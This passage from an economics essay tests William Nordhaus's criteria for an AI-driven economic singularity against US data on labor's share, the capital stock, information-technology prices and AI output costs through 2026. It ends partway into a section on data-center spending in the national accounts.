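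The table projects the rise in capital's share of nonfarm business output from 47.2 percent in mid-2026 to 80 percent. In the third column, the share rises by the same number of percentage points every year. In the fourth, its log odds rise by the same amount every year, so the share rises more slowly as it approaches 100 percent. The 2019 compensation figure, 53.4 percent, is an estimate the Bureau of Economic Analysis published in 2023.

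| Source of the pace | Points a year | 80% at constant points | 80% at constant log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's trend since 2000 | 0.47 | 2096 | 2106 |
| Compensation share of GDI, 2019 to 2025 | 0.42 | 2105 | 2116 |
| Compensation share of GDI, 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 0.53 | 2088 | 2097 |
| Business labor share, 2017 to 2025 | 0.24 | 2161 | 2178 |
| Business labor share, year to second quarter of 2026 | 1.8 | 2045 | 2047 |

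The choice of period affects the date much more than the choice between points and log odds. Using log odds delays the date by at most 20 years, while the two periods for the business sector give dates more than a century apart.

Nordhaus's own model predicts that the log odds will rise faster and faster, unlike in any of these projections. With the saving rate of 24 percent used earlier, the model has capital's share rising from 47.2 percent today to 80 percent in the early 2060s, decades before most of the dates in the table. The log odds initially rise by 0.026 a year in the simulation, which is not far from the actual pace of about 0.02 a year since 2019 on the compensation measure. But rising markups or heavier spending on software could produce the same pace.

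### Why labor's share fell in 2026

Labor's share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than productivity and prices combined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes all three growth rates, so we can see which of them changed.

| Business sector, growth over four quarters | To second quarter of 2025 | To second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly compensation | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Labor productivity | 2.1% | 2.1% |
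| Output prices | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Labor's share (change relative to its level) | +0.1% | −3.3% |

Productivity grew at the same rate in both years. Faster price increases account for more than three quarters of the difference in labor's share, and slower pay growth accounts for the rest. In the second quarter of 2026, output prices in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 7.0 percent, according to the first estimate by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while hourly pay rose by less than 3 percent.

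This pattern does not look like AI replacing workers. Labor's share fell by about 1.8 percentage points over the year, or 3.3 percent of labor's income. For replacement alone to cause that fall, AI would have had to take over work that earned 3.3 percent of all pay, and firms would have had to keep all the savings. Hours worked would then have fallen, or output per hour would have grown faster if the displaced workers had found other jobs. Instead, hours rose by 0.4 percent and productivity growth did not change. AI could still have held down wages by making workers afraid to ask for a raise, which would show up only in slower pay growth.

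Roytburg mentions inflation driven by oil prices in the spring and summer of 2026. Because the United States produces a lot of oil, a jump in oil prices raises domestic profits immediately, while wages adjust slowly. But energy cannot be the whole explanation, because consumer prices excluding food and energy also rose quickly, at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

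If a temporary price shock lowered labor's share, the share should recover once inflation slows. Consumer price inflation slowed to an annual rate of 2.1 percent in the third quarter, yet profits rose by another $206 billion. Newsroom America reported that labor cost per unit of output in nonfarm business fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent. If prices in that sector rose at the same rate as GDP prices, about 1.8 percent, labor's share fell by another 0.3 points, to about 52.5 percent. This is only weak evidence against the oil explanation, because one quarter is too short for wages to catch up.

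Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose at an annual rate of 43 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the fastest since the same quarter of 2021. Employees did not regain the share of income they lost during the previous burst of inflation. Their compensation fell from 53.4 percent of GDI in 2019 to 51.7 percent in 2022, and then kept drifting down. A price shock may therefore start a decline in employees' share that weak competition makes permanent.

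These dates also limit how much of the fall AI can explain. The compensation share has fallen 3.8 points since 2019, but 1.7 points of that came by 2022, before most firms had tried generative AI. Another 0.8 points came between 2022 and 2025, and the remaining 1.3 points came with the profit surge of 2026.

Gregory Daco attributes the falling labor share partly to ordinary automation and restrained hiring, which is also how he explains the productivity gains. He told Roytburg that profit margins had reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP, and he thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains in a few firms. He sees no reason for labor's share to stop falling at 50 percent. Ordinary automation could explain a slow decline over decades, but not a sudden drop in a year of ordinary productivity growth. Concentration could explain how firms raised prices so much faster than costs rose, although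 Daco's figures for the whole economy do not show that it did.

### Evidence that would identify AI

Data by industry could separate several of these explanations. If oil is responsible, labor's share should fall most in energy and recover there when oil gets cheaper. If AI is replacing workers, labor's share should fall most where firms use AI most, such as in software and customer support, and hours worked should fall relative to output in the same industries. Automation lowers costs, so where firms compete it should lower prices relative to those in other industries, while rising market power should raise them.

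An economist could also divide the nonlabor share into the cost of capital and pure profit, as Barkai did, and look at AI equipment separately. In Nordhaus's model, users of AI would spend a growing part of their revenue on renting or replacing machines. If that part of revenue stayed constant while profits rose, the increase in the measured capital share would not be evidence that α was rising.

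Comparing firms would help with timing. If AI is replacing workers, labor's share should fall within a firm after it adopts AI, and by more than at similar firms that haven't. If the aggregate share falls only because firms with few employees gain customers, the cause may be better products or market power rather than the replacement of workers.

Even firm-level data may not completely separate the effects of AI from those of market power, because AI can increase market power, as software apparently did in Aum and Shin's Korean data. A firm that automates before its rivals can keep its old prices and take the whole saving as profit. This raises its markup, which falls if the rivals catch up, so researchers would have to follow firms for several years to distinguish a temporary lead from a lasting change in production.

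## Testing whether information capital is taking over the capital stock

Higher markups can raise capital's share of income without adding to the capital stock, so two of Nordhaus's tests use the stock itself. One compares it with output, and the other measures information capital's share of it. In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus found that private capital had slowly shrunk relative to output since 1960, while information capital had grown relative to output and become a larger part of the stock.

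### What the model predicts for the capital-output ratio

In the growth model, the capital-output ratio in efficiency units depends only on capital's share of income:

AK/Y = (α/a)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here α is capital's share and a is the weight on capital in the production function. With σ at 1.25 the exponent is 5, so doubling the share from 40 to 80 percent multiplies the ratio by 2^5, or 32. The ratio cannot rise forever, because α cannot exceed one. It can only triple as the share rises from 80 to 100 percent.

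Subtracting output growth from the growth of effective capital gives the ratio's own growth rate:

growth of AK/Y = (1 − α) × (h + growth of K − n)

The first factor shrinks as capital's share rises. The table applies both formulas to the simulated economy described earlier, where 24 percent of output is saved and machines improve by 10 percent a year. The last column counts plain machines rather than efficiency units.

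| Capital share | Year | AK/Y (year 0 = 1) | Growth of AK/Y | K/Y (years of output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 9.1% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 29 | 13 | 8.3% | 2.1 |
| 70% | 51 | 69 | 7.1% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 61 | 135 | 6.2% | 0.9 |

The "accelerating rise" that Nordhaus tests for is thus an acceleration in the level of AK/Y. The percentage growth rate of AK/Y slows until the singularity. The ratio of plain machines to output, K/Y, falls throughout because each machine becomes increasingly productive.

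The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left this test off its scoreboard because the direction of the effect is ambiguous. The ratio of capital to output may rise at first, if some kinds of capital multiply before automation raises output much, and then fall as each unit of capital produces more. In Nordhaus's model, this later effect lowers the ratio only when capital is counted in plain machines rather than efficiency units. But automation could raise a, the weight on capital, which the model holds constant. With an exponent of 5, a 10 percent increase in a lowers AK/Y, the ratio in efficiency units, by 38 percent at a given capital share, so this ratio could also fall during a takeoff.

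A rising AK/Y is also weak evidence for a singularity, because it rises just as readily in an economy heading for stagnation. In the simulation, AK/Y rises 2.5-fold in ten years with σ at 1.25. With σ at 0.5 and everything else unchanged, it rises 2.9-fold, even though capital's share shrinks. A rising ratio shows that effective capital is growing faster than output. Evidence about substitution comes only from comparing the ratio with the capital share, since the two rise together when σ is above one and move in opposite directions when it is below one.

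### Nordhaus's result

Nordhaus divided the Bureau of Economic Analysis's real stocks by the output of the business sector. The table shows the average annual growth of the ratio.

| Type of capital | 1960–1990 | 1990–2000 | 2000–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private fixed assets | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| Information-processing equipment | 6.4% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Research and development | 2.5% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
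| Software | 18.2% | 10.2% | 3.2% |

He called the increases for information capital modest, concluded that information capital was too small a part of the stock to raise the overall ratio, and rated the test negative. However, the first row matches the model poorly, because most private capital is buildings, which the model counts with labor. The second row is closer to the model's definition of capital. Its growth of 4 to 6 percent a year is not far below the simulated rate. The slowdown over time is not evidence against a singularity, because growth slows in the simulation too.

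Combining these ratios with the value of the assets gives a better argument. Between 1990 and 2012, information-processing equipment grew about 2.7-fold relative to output, yet its share of the value of all private capital fell from 4.5 to 3.7 percent, as one would expect with σ below one. Software grew nearly fourfold relative to output and its share rose from 0.7 to 1.6 percent, which fits σ above one and agrees with Aum and Shin's finding that software replaces labor more easily than equipment does.

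### Which ratio the official stock resembles

*Private Fixed Investment* (2019), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), defines fixed assets as produced assets that are used repeatedly or continuously in production for more than a year. BEA estimates the stock of these assets by adding up past investment and subtracting depreciation. Its *Fixed Assets* explains that the current-cost value of the stock reflects changes in both prices and volume, while the real stock is an index of volume alone.

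Suppose a firm owns a $9 million building and 100 servers worth $1 million. The price of a server then falls by half, and the firm buys another 100. At current cost, servers still make up 10 percent of the firm's capital, even though their real quantity has doubled. Shares of the capital stock should use current cost, as Nordhaus's do, while the capital-output test needs real quantities.

BEA calculates the real capital stock with quality-adjusted prices, so in principle it resembles AK rather than K. In practice, it includes only the improvement that the price index measures. The official price index for computers rose by 6 percent between 2021 and 2025, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*. The official quantity of computers for those years is therefore close to a count of dollars spent, which is closer to K than to AK. If the official capital-output ratio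 falls from here, the fall could be interpreted as a sign either that capital is not improving fast enough for a singularity or that each machine is producing more, as it would during a takeoff.

### The capital-output ratio since 2012

The growth rate of the capital-output ratio is the growth rate of capital per hour worked minus that of output per hour worked. For private nonfarm business, the Bureau of Labor Statistics productivity figures given earlier put it at 0.7 percent a year in the 1990s and from 2000 to 2007, 0.3 percent from 2007 to 2019, and zero from 2019 to 2025.

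These figures have the opposite sign from Nordhaus's for the 1990s, partly because they leave out housing and partly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics weights each asset by what it costs to use for a year. A million dollars of servers, which soon need replacing, therefore counts for more than a million dollars of warehouses. This weighting is closer to the model's α, so these figures are the better test, and they don't show an accelerating rise either.

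The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) extend the stock figures to the end of 2025. Unlike Nordhaus's data, they include government assets. Net investment is spending minus depreciation, so dividing it by the stock at the start of the year gives the stock's growth rate, excluding price changes.

| Type of capital | Stock, end of 2024 (billions) | Net investment, 2025 (billions) | Growth before price changes | Share of stock, end of 2023 | Share of stock, end of 2025 |
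|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structures | $73,687 | $803 | 1.1% | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| Equipment | $10,729 | $241 | 2.2% | 11.7% | 11.8% |
| Software | $1,433 | $140 | 9.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Research and development | $4,986 | $225 | 4.5% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| All fixed assets | $91,549 | $1,488 | 1.6% | 100% | 100% |

The whole capital stock grew by 1.6 percent, less than labor productivity did, so it probably shrank a little relative to output. Software grew several times as fast as output. This still fits Nordhaus's description of a large, slow-growing stock with a small part that is growing quickly.

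### The share of information capital

For the second test, Nordhaus calculated each asset's share of private capital at current cost.

| Type of capital | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| of which computers | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Intellectual property products | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| of which software | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| of which research and development | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

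Intellectual property products also include films, books and other artistic originals. Nordhaus rated the test positive because information capital as a whole was a growing share of the capital stock, but he was surprised that the share of computers and other information-processing equipment had fallen. His estimates of substitution, discussed earlier, imply that the share of computers rose in the 1990s and fell only after 2000.

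The surprising fall in information-processing equipment's share of the capital stock is partly due to the choice of denominator. This equipment made up 24 percent of all nonresidential equipment in both 1990 and 2012. Its share of the capital stock fell only because equipment in general declined relative to buildings and intellectual property.

The choice of numerator matters more. Intellectual property includes drug companies' research, but a patent on a medicine doesn't replace workers. Without research and artistic originals, information capital consists of software and information-processing equipment, which is closer to the idea of machines replacing people. The share of this narrower category barely changed between 1990 and 2012, going from 5.2 percent to 5.3 percent, so Nordhaus's positive result depends on including research and development.

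### Updating the share

Private intellectual property was worth $5.4 trillion at the end of 2024, according to FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*. That was 7.7 percent of private capital as the Federal Reserve measures it. The share has grown at a relative rate of 1.6 percent a year since 2012, the same as from 1960 to 2012.

The share has risen faster since 2023, with software and research together going from 6.7 to 7.2 percent of all fixed assets in two years. Research accounted for three quarters of the increase, but software would have gained more at constant prices. Federal Reserve data show net software investment of $140 billion in 2025, but the value of the software stock rose by only $92 billion because falling prices reduced it by about $51 billion, according to FRED. Meanwhile the value of structures rose by $3 trillion, and nearly three quarters of that came from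 higher prices rather than new construction. Information capital's current-cost share can therefore stay low during an investment boom simply because building costs are rising.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks three narrower shares to reduce the influence of buildings. As of July 2026, information-processing equipment had returned to its early-2000s share of nonresidential equipment. Software was growing relative to research and development, and the two together were still growing relative to other nonresidential capital. The equipment share is the most informative of the three because its rise reverses the decline in equipment that had surprised Nordhaus, though the share has been this high before.

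Nordhaus also extrapolated the share of information capital at its 1960–2012 growth rate and found that it would not pass 80 percent within the next century. In his figures, information-processing equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012. At that rate, their share would reach 80 percent in about 2150. Intellectual property alone would reach it in the 2170s at its pace since 2012. Software and research, at their faster pace since 2023, would reach it in about 2088, or in about 2120 if the log odds of their share rise at a constant rate. Two years are too few to establish a trend, and the 80 percent threshold is questionable.

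### Fast depreciation and the 80 percent threshold

Nordhaus took the threshold from his simulation, where it refers to capital's share of *income*, and applied it to information capital's share of the *stock*. The two shares can differ greatly because information capital wears out or becomes obsolete quickly.

Because computers depreciate faster than buildings, their share of capital depends on whether it is measured by investment, stock or income. A hypothetical economy spends $100 billion a year on computers, which lose 35 percent of their value annually, and $100 billion on buildings, which lose 3 percent. Each stock stops growing when depreciation equals new spending, at $286 billion for computers and $3,333 billion for buildings. Computers then receive half of all investment but make up only 8 percent of the stock. If investors also require a return of 5 percent, a dollar of computers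 must earn 40 cents a year and a dollar of buildings 8 cents, so computers earn 30 percent of all capital income.

In this economy, computers would account for 80 percent of capital income once they made up 44 percent of the capital stock. They would reach 80 percent of the stock only if they made up 98 percent of all investment. An economy could therefore go through a singularity long before its capital stock met Nordhaus's criterion, and his projection of more than a century overstates the time remaining even if the trend is right.

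The official data show the same gap between spending and stock. In *Old/New*, a dashboard of economic data, Dror Poleg calculates that intellectual property received 40.5 percent of new business investment in 2024 but made up only 15.1 percent of business capital. Software is the extreme case. Gross investment in it averaged $888 billion in 2025, according to FRED, but about 84 cents of every dollar replaced software that had lost its value.

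AI chips belong to the same class of short-lived assets. Private investment in computers rose from $179 billion in 2024 to $271 billion in 2025, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment*, mostly before the boom in data-center spending had ended. Yet even before depreciation, $271 billion is less than 0.4 percent of private capital.

The assumed life of the chips determines how much of that spending remains in the stock. If firms buy $100 billion of chips a year and each chip loses its value evenly over three years, the stock settles at $150 billion. With a life of six years, it settles at $300 billion. A chip may run for much longer than six years, but its value falls once newer chips can do the same work with less electricity.

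A four-year-old chip worth a fifth of its original price may still perform every computation it could when new. If the price index reflects the improvement in new chips, most of the old chip's loss of value is recorded as a fall in price, and the real capital stock still includes most of its capacity. If the index doesn't reflect the improvement and depreciation follows resale values, the real stock shrinks as though the chip had worn out. Because official computer prices are flat, the official stock may omit both the higher capacity of new chips and the remaining capacity of old ones.

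### Counting computing power directly

An economist could measure computing power without price indexes or depreciation schedules by adding up the operations per second that all installed AI chips can perform. Official quantities can't replace this count. According to FRED data, US spending on computers rose by 51 percent in 2025 and their official price rose by 1.6 percent, which implies that real investment grew by 49 percent.

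That total covers ordinary business computers as well as AI servers, so computing power for AI could be growing much faster than the total. If AI servers made up a third of American computer purchases in 2024 and grew 2.5-fold while all other purchases stayed the same, the total would grow by only 50 percent. Comparing the official figures with a count of AI chips would require official data on AI servers alone.

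A physical count of chips, however, does not measure their economic value, and neither does the falling cost of computation. Using the count in the growth model also requires the chips' share of income and their elasticity of substitution.

Suppose AI chips earn 0.5 percent of national income and their effective capital grows 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 in logarithms. At first, the chips would add only about 0.5 percentage points to annual growth. If σ is 1.25, however, the log odds of their income share would rise by 0.18 a year, and the share would reach 80 percent in about 36 years. If σ is 0.5, the share would fall by more than half in the first year. The 36-year figure is not a forecast, because computing power would have to grow about 300-trillion-fold in that time. But it shows how much Nordhaus's projection of more than a century depends on measuring information capital by its share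 of the capital stock, which changes slowly.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

A count of operations per second still leaves out improvements in how much each operation achieves. If a better algorithm lets a company train an equally capable AI model with half the operations, the same chips do twice as much useful work.

In the model, this progress is part of A, but very little of it enters the official stock. Suppose a company owns $10 billion of chips and spends $1 billion on research that doubles the useful work each chip can do. Its effective capital doubles, but its recorded capital rises by only 10 percent because BEA values research at cost. If competitors learn the method from a published paper, their effective capital also doubles, with no recorded investment.

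Algorithmic progress could therefore raise AK/Y quickly while both stock tests stayed flat. In the example above, if algorithms also doubled the work done by each operation every year, effective capital would grow fivefold a year, and the 36 years would fall to about 21. The current-cost share would rise only if better algorithms led firms to spend more on chips and software relative to other capital. Firms might instead spend less, because a firm with a fixed amount of work needs fewer chips when each one does more.

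Progress in algorithms depends partly on chips, though. If laboratories can test new algorithms only in large experiments, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, a shortage of chips would slow the improvement in A as well as the growth of K.

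## Reading the prices of information technology

Several of Nordhaus's tests use quality-adjusted prices to convert spending on computers and software into quantities. Prices also matter because, in Nordhaus's argument, cheaper information starts the move toward a singularity. In 2026 computers became more expensive, but the price of getting a given result from an AI model kept falling fast.

### How statisticians adjust for quality

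The basic method is to follow the price of one unchanged product. If a laptop sells for $1,000 in January and $950 in June, its price has fallen by 5 percent. This is harder when the manufacturer replaces the laptop. Suppose a new model appears in June for $1,000, with twice the memory and a 20 percent faster processor. If shops sell both models that month, statisticians can treat the $50 difference as the value of the improvement and follow the new model from then on. But if the old model still sold for $1,000, they would record no improvement.

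Statisticians can instead estimate what buyers pay for each feature by using a hedonic regression, which relates the prices of many models to their characteristics. Suppose that, across 200 laptops, doubling the memory adds 8 percent to the price and a 20 percent faster processor adds 7 percent. The new laptop is then worth about 1.16 times as much as the old one (1.08 × 1.07). Paying $1,000 for it is like paying $865 for the old one, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 13.5 percent since January.

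Price indexes can miss much of the improvement in smartphones. Bureau of Labor Statistics staff told Nordhaus that, as of 2016, the bureau made no explicit quality adjustment for them. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost the manufacturer about $20 and took pictures as good as those of a separate camera costing $100 to $200. Even an adjustment based on the cost of parts would have included only $20 of improvement.

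Software prices are harder still to measure, because each version differs from the last and firms write much of their software for their own use, so it has no sale price. *Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021) describes two common solutions, which are to use a general price index, such as the one for GDP, or an index of input costs, such as programmers' pay. An input-cost index assumes that programmers never become more productive. If a bank spends $10 million on its programmers in each of two years and pay rates rise by 4 percent, statisticians using this index would calculate that the bank produced about 4 percent less software in the second year, even if new tools let the programmers write twice as much.

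### The long fall in the cost of computation

Nordhaus avoided having to value features by pricing a single service, a standard computation, in dollars adjusted for general inflation. He found that this price fell 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, the figure given earlier.

That can't be right as stated. A fall of 53 percent a year for 74 years would reduce the cost by a factor of about 10^24, but the vertical axis of Nordhaus's chart, which goes back to 1850, covers only 16 powers of ten. The chart fits if the number of computations per dollar *rose* by 53 percent a year, which means the cost fell by about 35 percent a year. Another remark in the published article, reproduced in *Professor Nordhaus*, supports this reading by equating a 100-million-fold increase in computing speed with about four decades of progress at recent rates, or growth of 58 percent a year.

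A fall of 35 percent also agrees better with other research. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) reports that early studies of quality-adjusted computer prices found declines of 15 to 30 percent a year, and later ones found 25 to 45 percent. The correction does not weaken Nordhaus's objection to forecasting growth from the cost of computation.

### When cheaper information raises growth

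Under Nordhaus's rule, information can come to dominate the economy only if its quantity grows faster than its relative price falls, because only then does its share of spending rise. This happens when σ is above one.

The rule applies both to what consumers buy and to what firms use in production. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described the unfavorable case. An orchestra needs as many musicians for a symphony as it did a century ago, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying concerts anyway, a growing share of spending goes to activities whose productivity barely improves, and total growth slows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus calls the opposite case "growth euphoria".

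His example has two goods, information and handicrafts, made with the same input. Suppose productivity grows by 10 percent a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, so the relative price of information falls by 10 percent a year. Growth in total consumption is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending. In the table, consumers start by spending equally on both goods, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them.

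| σ | Information's share after 50 years | Growth then | Information's share after 100 years | Growth then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 5.0% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 1.25 | 78% | 7.8% | 92% | 9.2% |

Even in the last row, growth cannot exceed 10 percent, the rate of the faster sector. When machines replace labor in production, feedback removes this ceiling, but a shift in consumption has no such feedback.

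The limit on growth could still be high. Between 1990 and 2012, the price of information equipment fell by 21 percent a year relative to other consumer goods. If such products came to account for nearly all consumer spending, growth would pass Nordhaus's 20 percent threshold but then level off.

### The test on American consumption

To see which case the United States resembles, Nordhaus used national accounts data on 89 categories of consumption, beginning in 1929. For each period, he regressed the change in a category's share of spending on the change in its relative price. The coefficient equals one minus the price elasticity of demand. A positive coefficient means spending shifted toward goods whose relative prices rose, as in the cost disease. A t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 means chance is an unlikely explanation.

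| Period | Coefficient | t-statistic | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 2.59 | 0.10 |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | −1.58 | 1.17 |
| 1929–2012 | 0.44 | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Shorter periods pooled | 0.19 | 2.10 | 0.81 |

Over the long run, Americans spent a slightly larger share of their money on goods that became relatively expensive. Nordhaus estimated that this lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year and concluded that demand pushed the economy toward stagnation.

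That conclusion holds for the whole record but not clearly for the years after 1990, when the coefficient is negative, as growth euphoria requires, but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The regression also gives the average response across many categories, and Nordhaus concedes that a single category with rapidly falling prices would be enough for growth euphoria if it came to dominate the budget. He therefore looked separately at information technology. The table shows four of his six categories, with average annual changes from 1990 to 2012 and the elasticities they imply.

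| Category | Relative price | Share of spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information equipment | −21.1% | +4.7% | 1.2 |
| Internet access | −5.4% | +24.7% | 5.6 |
| Video equipment | −11.1% | −1.8% | 0.8 |
| Photographic equipment | −3.2% | −6.1% | −0.9 |

Nordhaus found no consistent pattern of elastic demand in the six categories, and two of the implied elasticities do not measure how demand responds to price. The calculation works only when price is the main reason that spending changed. The figure for photographic equipment is −0.9 because people started taking pictures with their phones, not because lower prices made them buy less equipment. The figure of 5.6 for internet access is just as misleading, because hardly any households had access in 1990 and most would have signed up later even at a constant price.

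### Computer prices in 2026

The same problem now affects computers. The economist Dean Baker reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. He attributes the increase to demand for computer chips. Before the AI boom, these prices had fallen for decades.

His figure comes from the first estimate of third-quarter GDP and may have changed since. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put inflation in everything that US residents, firms and governments buy at 3.0 percent, and the bureau lowered this to 2.7 percent a month later. Consumer price inflation stayed at 2.1 percent, so the revision must have come mainly from the prices of investment goods or government purchases. Computer prices could be among those revised.

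Other evidence leaves little doubt that prices are rising. *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026) reports a JPMorgan Chase estimate that the prices of some memory chips will rise by as much as 400 percent between 2024 and the end of 2026. Apple raised laptop and iPad prices by about 15 to 25 percent in June. Consumer prices of software and computer accessories rose a record 14.5 percent in the year to May (*AI boom drives memory chip prices to ‘insane’ levels in US*, The Business Times, 2026). Computer prices rose at an annualized rate of 25 percent in the three months to October (*U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace*, EconoTimes, 2026).

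The elasticity formula used earlier for computers and software shows what goes wrong if an economist takes these data at face value. Suppose the relative price of computers rises by 13 percent in a year, while spending on them rises by 30 percent relative to spending on other capital goods. Then

σ = 1 − ln(1.30)/ln(1.13) = 1 − 0.262/0.122 ≈ −1.1

A negative σ would mean that firms buy more computers because computers have become more expensive. Firms did buy about 15 percent more computers relative to other capital (1.30 / 1.13). But lower production would have raised the price and reduced the quantity. Both rose, so demand must have increased.

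The example is not extreme. *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that spending on AI equipment rose by 37.4 percent in the third quarter, apparently at an annual rate. Relative to GDP, spending grew by about 29 percent if that figure is in current dollars, and by more if it is adjusted for inflation.

The data in the example are compatible with any value of σ, because the increase in demand can be whatever is needed to make the numbers fit:

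| True σ | Effect of the higher price on relative spending | Increase in demand needed to explain the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +13% | +15% |
| 0.5 | +6% | +22% |
| 1.25 | −3% | +34% |

With σ at 1.25, the value in Nordhaus's simulation, the higher price alone would reduce the share of spending that goes to computers. A rising share is therefore a sign of easy substitution only when supply is driving the price down. That condition does not hold in 2026, so the growing share of information-processing equipment does not count as a success for Nordhaus's test.

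The price increase also affects the speed of the process. In the growth model, people can always turn a dollar of saving into a dollar's worth of machines that are better than last year's. If the quality-adjusted price rises by 13 percent, the same saving buys about 12 percent fewer machines of a given quality. Nordhaus's 2015 list of tests included an ever faster fall in the prices of capital goods, and the recent data clearly fail that test. The shortage may not last. If chip makers add enough capacity to push prices down again, buyers' response will be more informative about σ than anything that happened in 2026.

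### The price of AI output

Firms that replace workers with AI want documents, code or answers rather than chips themselves, and the price of this output has fallen, unlike the price of chips. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the decline for the research group Epoch AI, using five benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

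In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66 percent a quarter. Two years later, it falls by 32 percent a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up.

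Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2 on another. All of these declines are much faster than the 35 percent annual fall in the cost of a computation, a factor of about 1.5.

Nils Lehr, a reader of the Epoch AI article, objected that investors are subsidizing AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may not reflect better technology. Subsidies can greatly distort the level of prices, but they can't explain such a steep trend for long. If a provider initially covered its costs and then cut its prices 13-fold each year through subsidies alone, it would charge about 8 cents per dollar of cost after one year and less than 1 cent after two.

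A second reader's objection is more serious for the question of replacing labor. Firms that use AI for open-ended work also pay for failed attempts, software to manage the model and people to check the results. If a task costs $1 in AI fees and $9 in human review, a 13-fold fall in the fees lowers the total from $10 to $9.08, or by about 9 percent. The total is the price that matters for substitution, and it falls quickly only if firms can also automate or skip the review.

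The choice of price changes the sign of the elasticity in the earlier example. Suppose spending on AI output also rises by 30 percent relative to other spending. If the price of AI output falls 13-fold, the formula gives 1 + 0.262/2.565, or about 1.1, instead of −1.1. Part of the "increase in demand" for computers is then a normal response to the lower price of AI output. Better algorithms let each chip do more useful work, which makes the work cheaper and the chips more valuable.

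An estimate of 1.1 is still not good evidence that σ exceeds one, because the share may be rising for reasons other than the lower price, such as companies building data centers for customers they expect to have later. Nordhaus's rule is also harder to satisfy at this pace. For AI output to take a growing share of spending, its quantity, measured at constant capability, must grow more than 13-fold a year. Short-run evidence from the OpenRouter marketplace, where the elasticity is about one or lower, suggests that usage may only just keep up.

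### Do official price indexes capture the fall?

None of the official figures for 2026 measures the price of AI output. A price index for computers can correctly rise by 13 percent while the cost of an AI model's answer falls by 92 percent, because the index covers the machine and not the algorithms that run on it.

The usual method would also work poorly for an official index of AI services. The 18-month fall in the cost of answering a science question came from replacing one model with another, and an index that followed the price of o3 would not have recorded it. The problem is worse for subscriptions. If the provider of a $20 monthly subscription replaces the model with a better one, the recorded price does not change. A hedonic regression could use benchmark scores as the characteristics, but buyers may value an improvement much less than the scores suggest, or not at all if an older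 model already met their needs.

Investment in developing AI models creates a further gap. If statisticians measure its price by the cost of researchers and computing power, then when computing power becomes more expensive, as in 2026, a laboratory that spends the same amount as last year appears to have invested less, no matter how much better its new model is.

The effect of mismeasured AI prices on GDP depends on who buys the services. When a firm uses AI services in production, the errors in the seller's output and the buyer's inputs cancel, as they do for internet access. When households buy the services, the error remains in GDP. Suppose households spend 0.1 percent of GDP, about $31 billion a year, on AI services whose true price falls 13-fold a year while the official index stays flat. Official figures would then understate growth by about 0.26 percentage points a year. A 13-fold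 fall in price is far outside Nordhaus's upper limit for unmeasured progress in consumer technology, which was 10 percentage points a year. For the error to hide 3 percentage points of annual growth, households would have to spend about 1.2 percent of GDP, or $360 billion a year, on AI services and value each fall in the cost of a benchmark score as fully as a fall in the price of anything else they buy.

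## AI data-center spending in the national accounts, 2024 to 2026

Computer prices rose in 2026 because technology companies were competing for chips to put into data centers, the buildings full of servers that run AI models. Spending on data centers is now large enough to affect GDP growth, and building one adds to GDP whether or not anyone later has a use for it. In the growth model, the acceleration that Nordhaus's tests are designed to detect comes from what the machines produce once they are running. Growth from data-center spending could therefore be mistaken for the start of that acceleration.

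### Where a data center enters GDP

The national accounts have no line for AI. BEA records a data center's parts under several headings and its services under others. The table mostly follows *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga of the Bank of Italy.

| Purchase | Heading in GDP |
|---|---|
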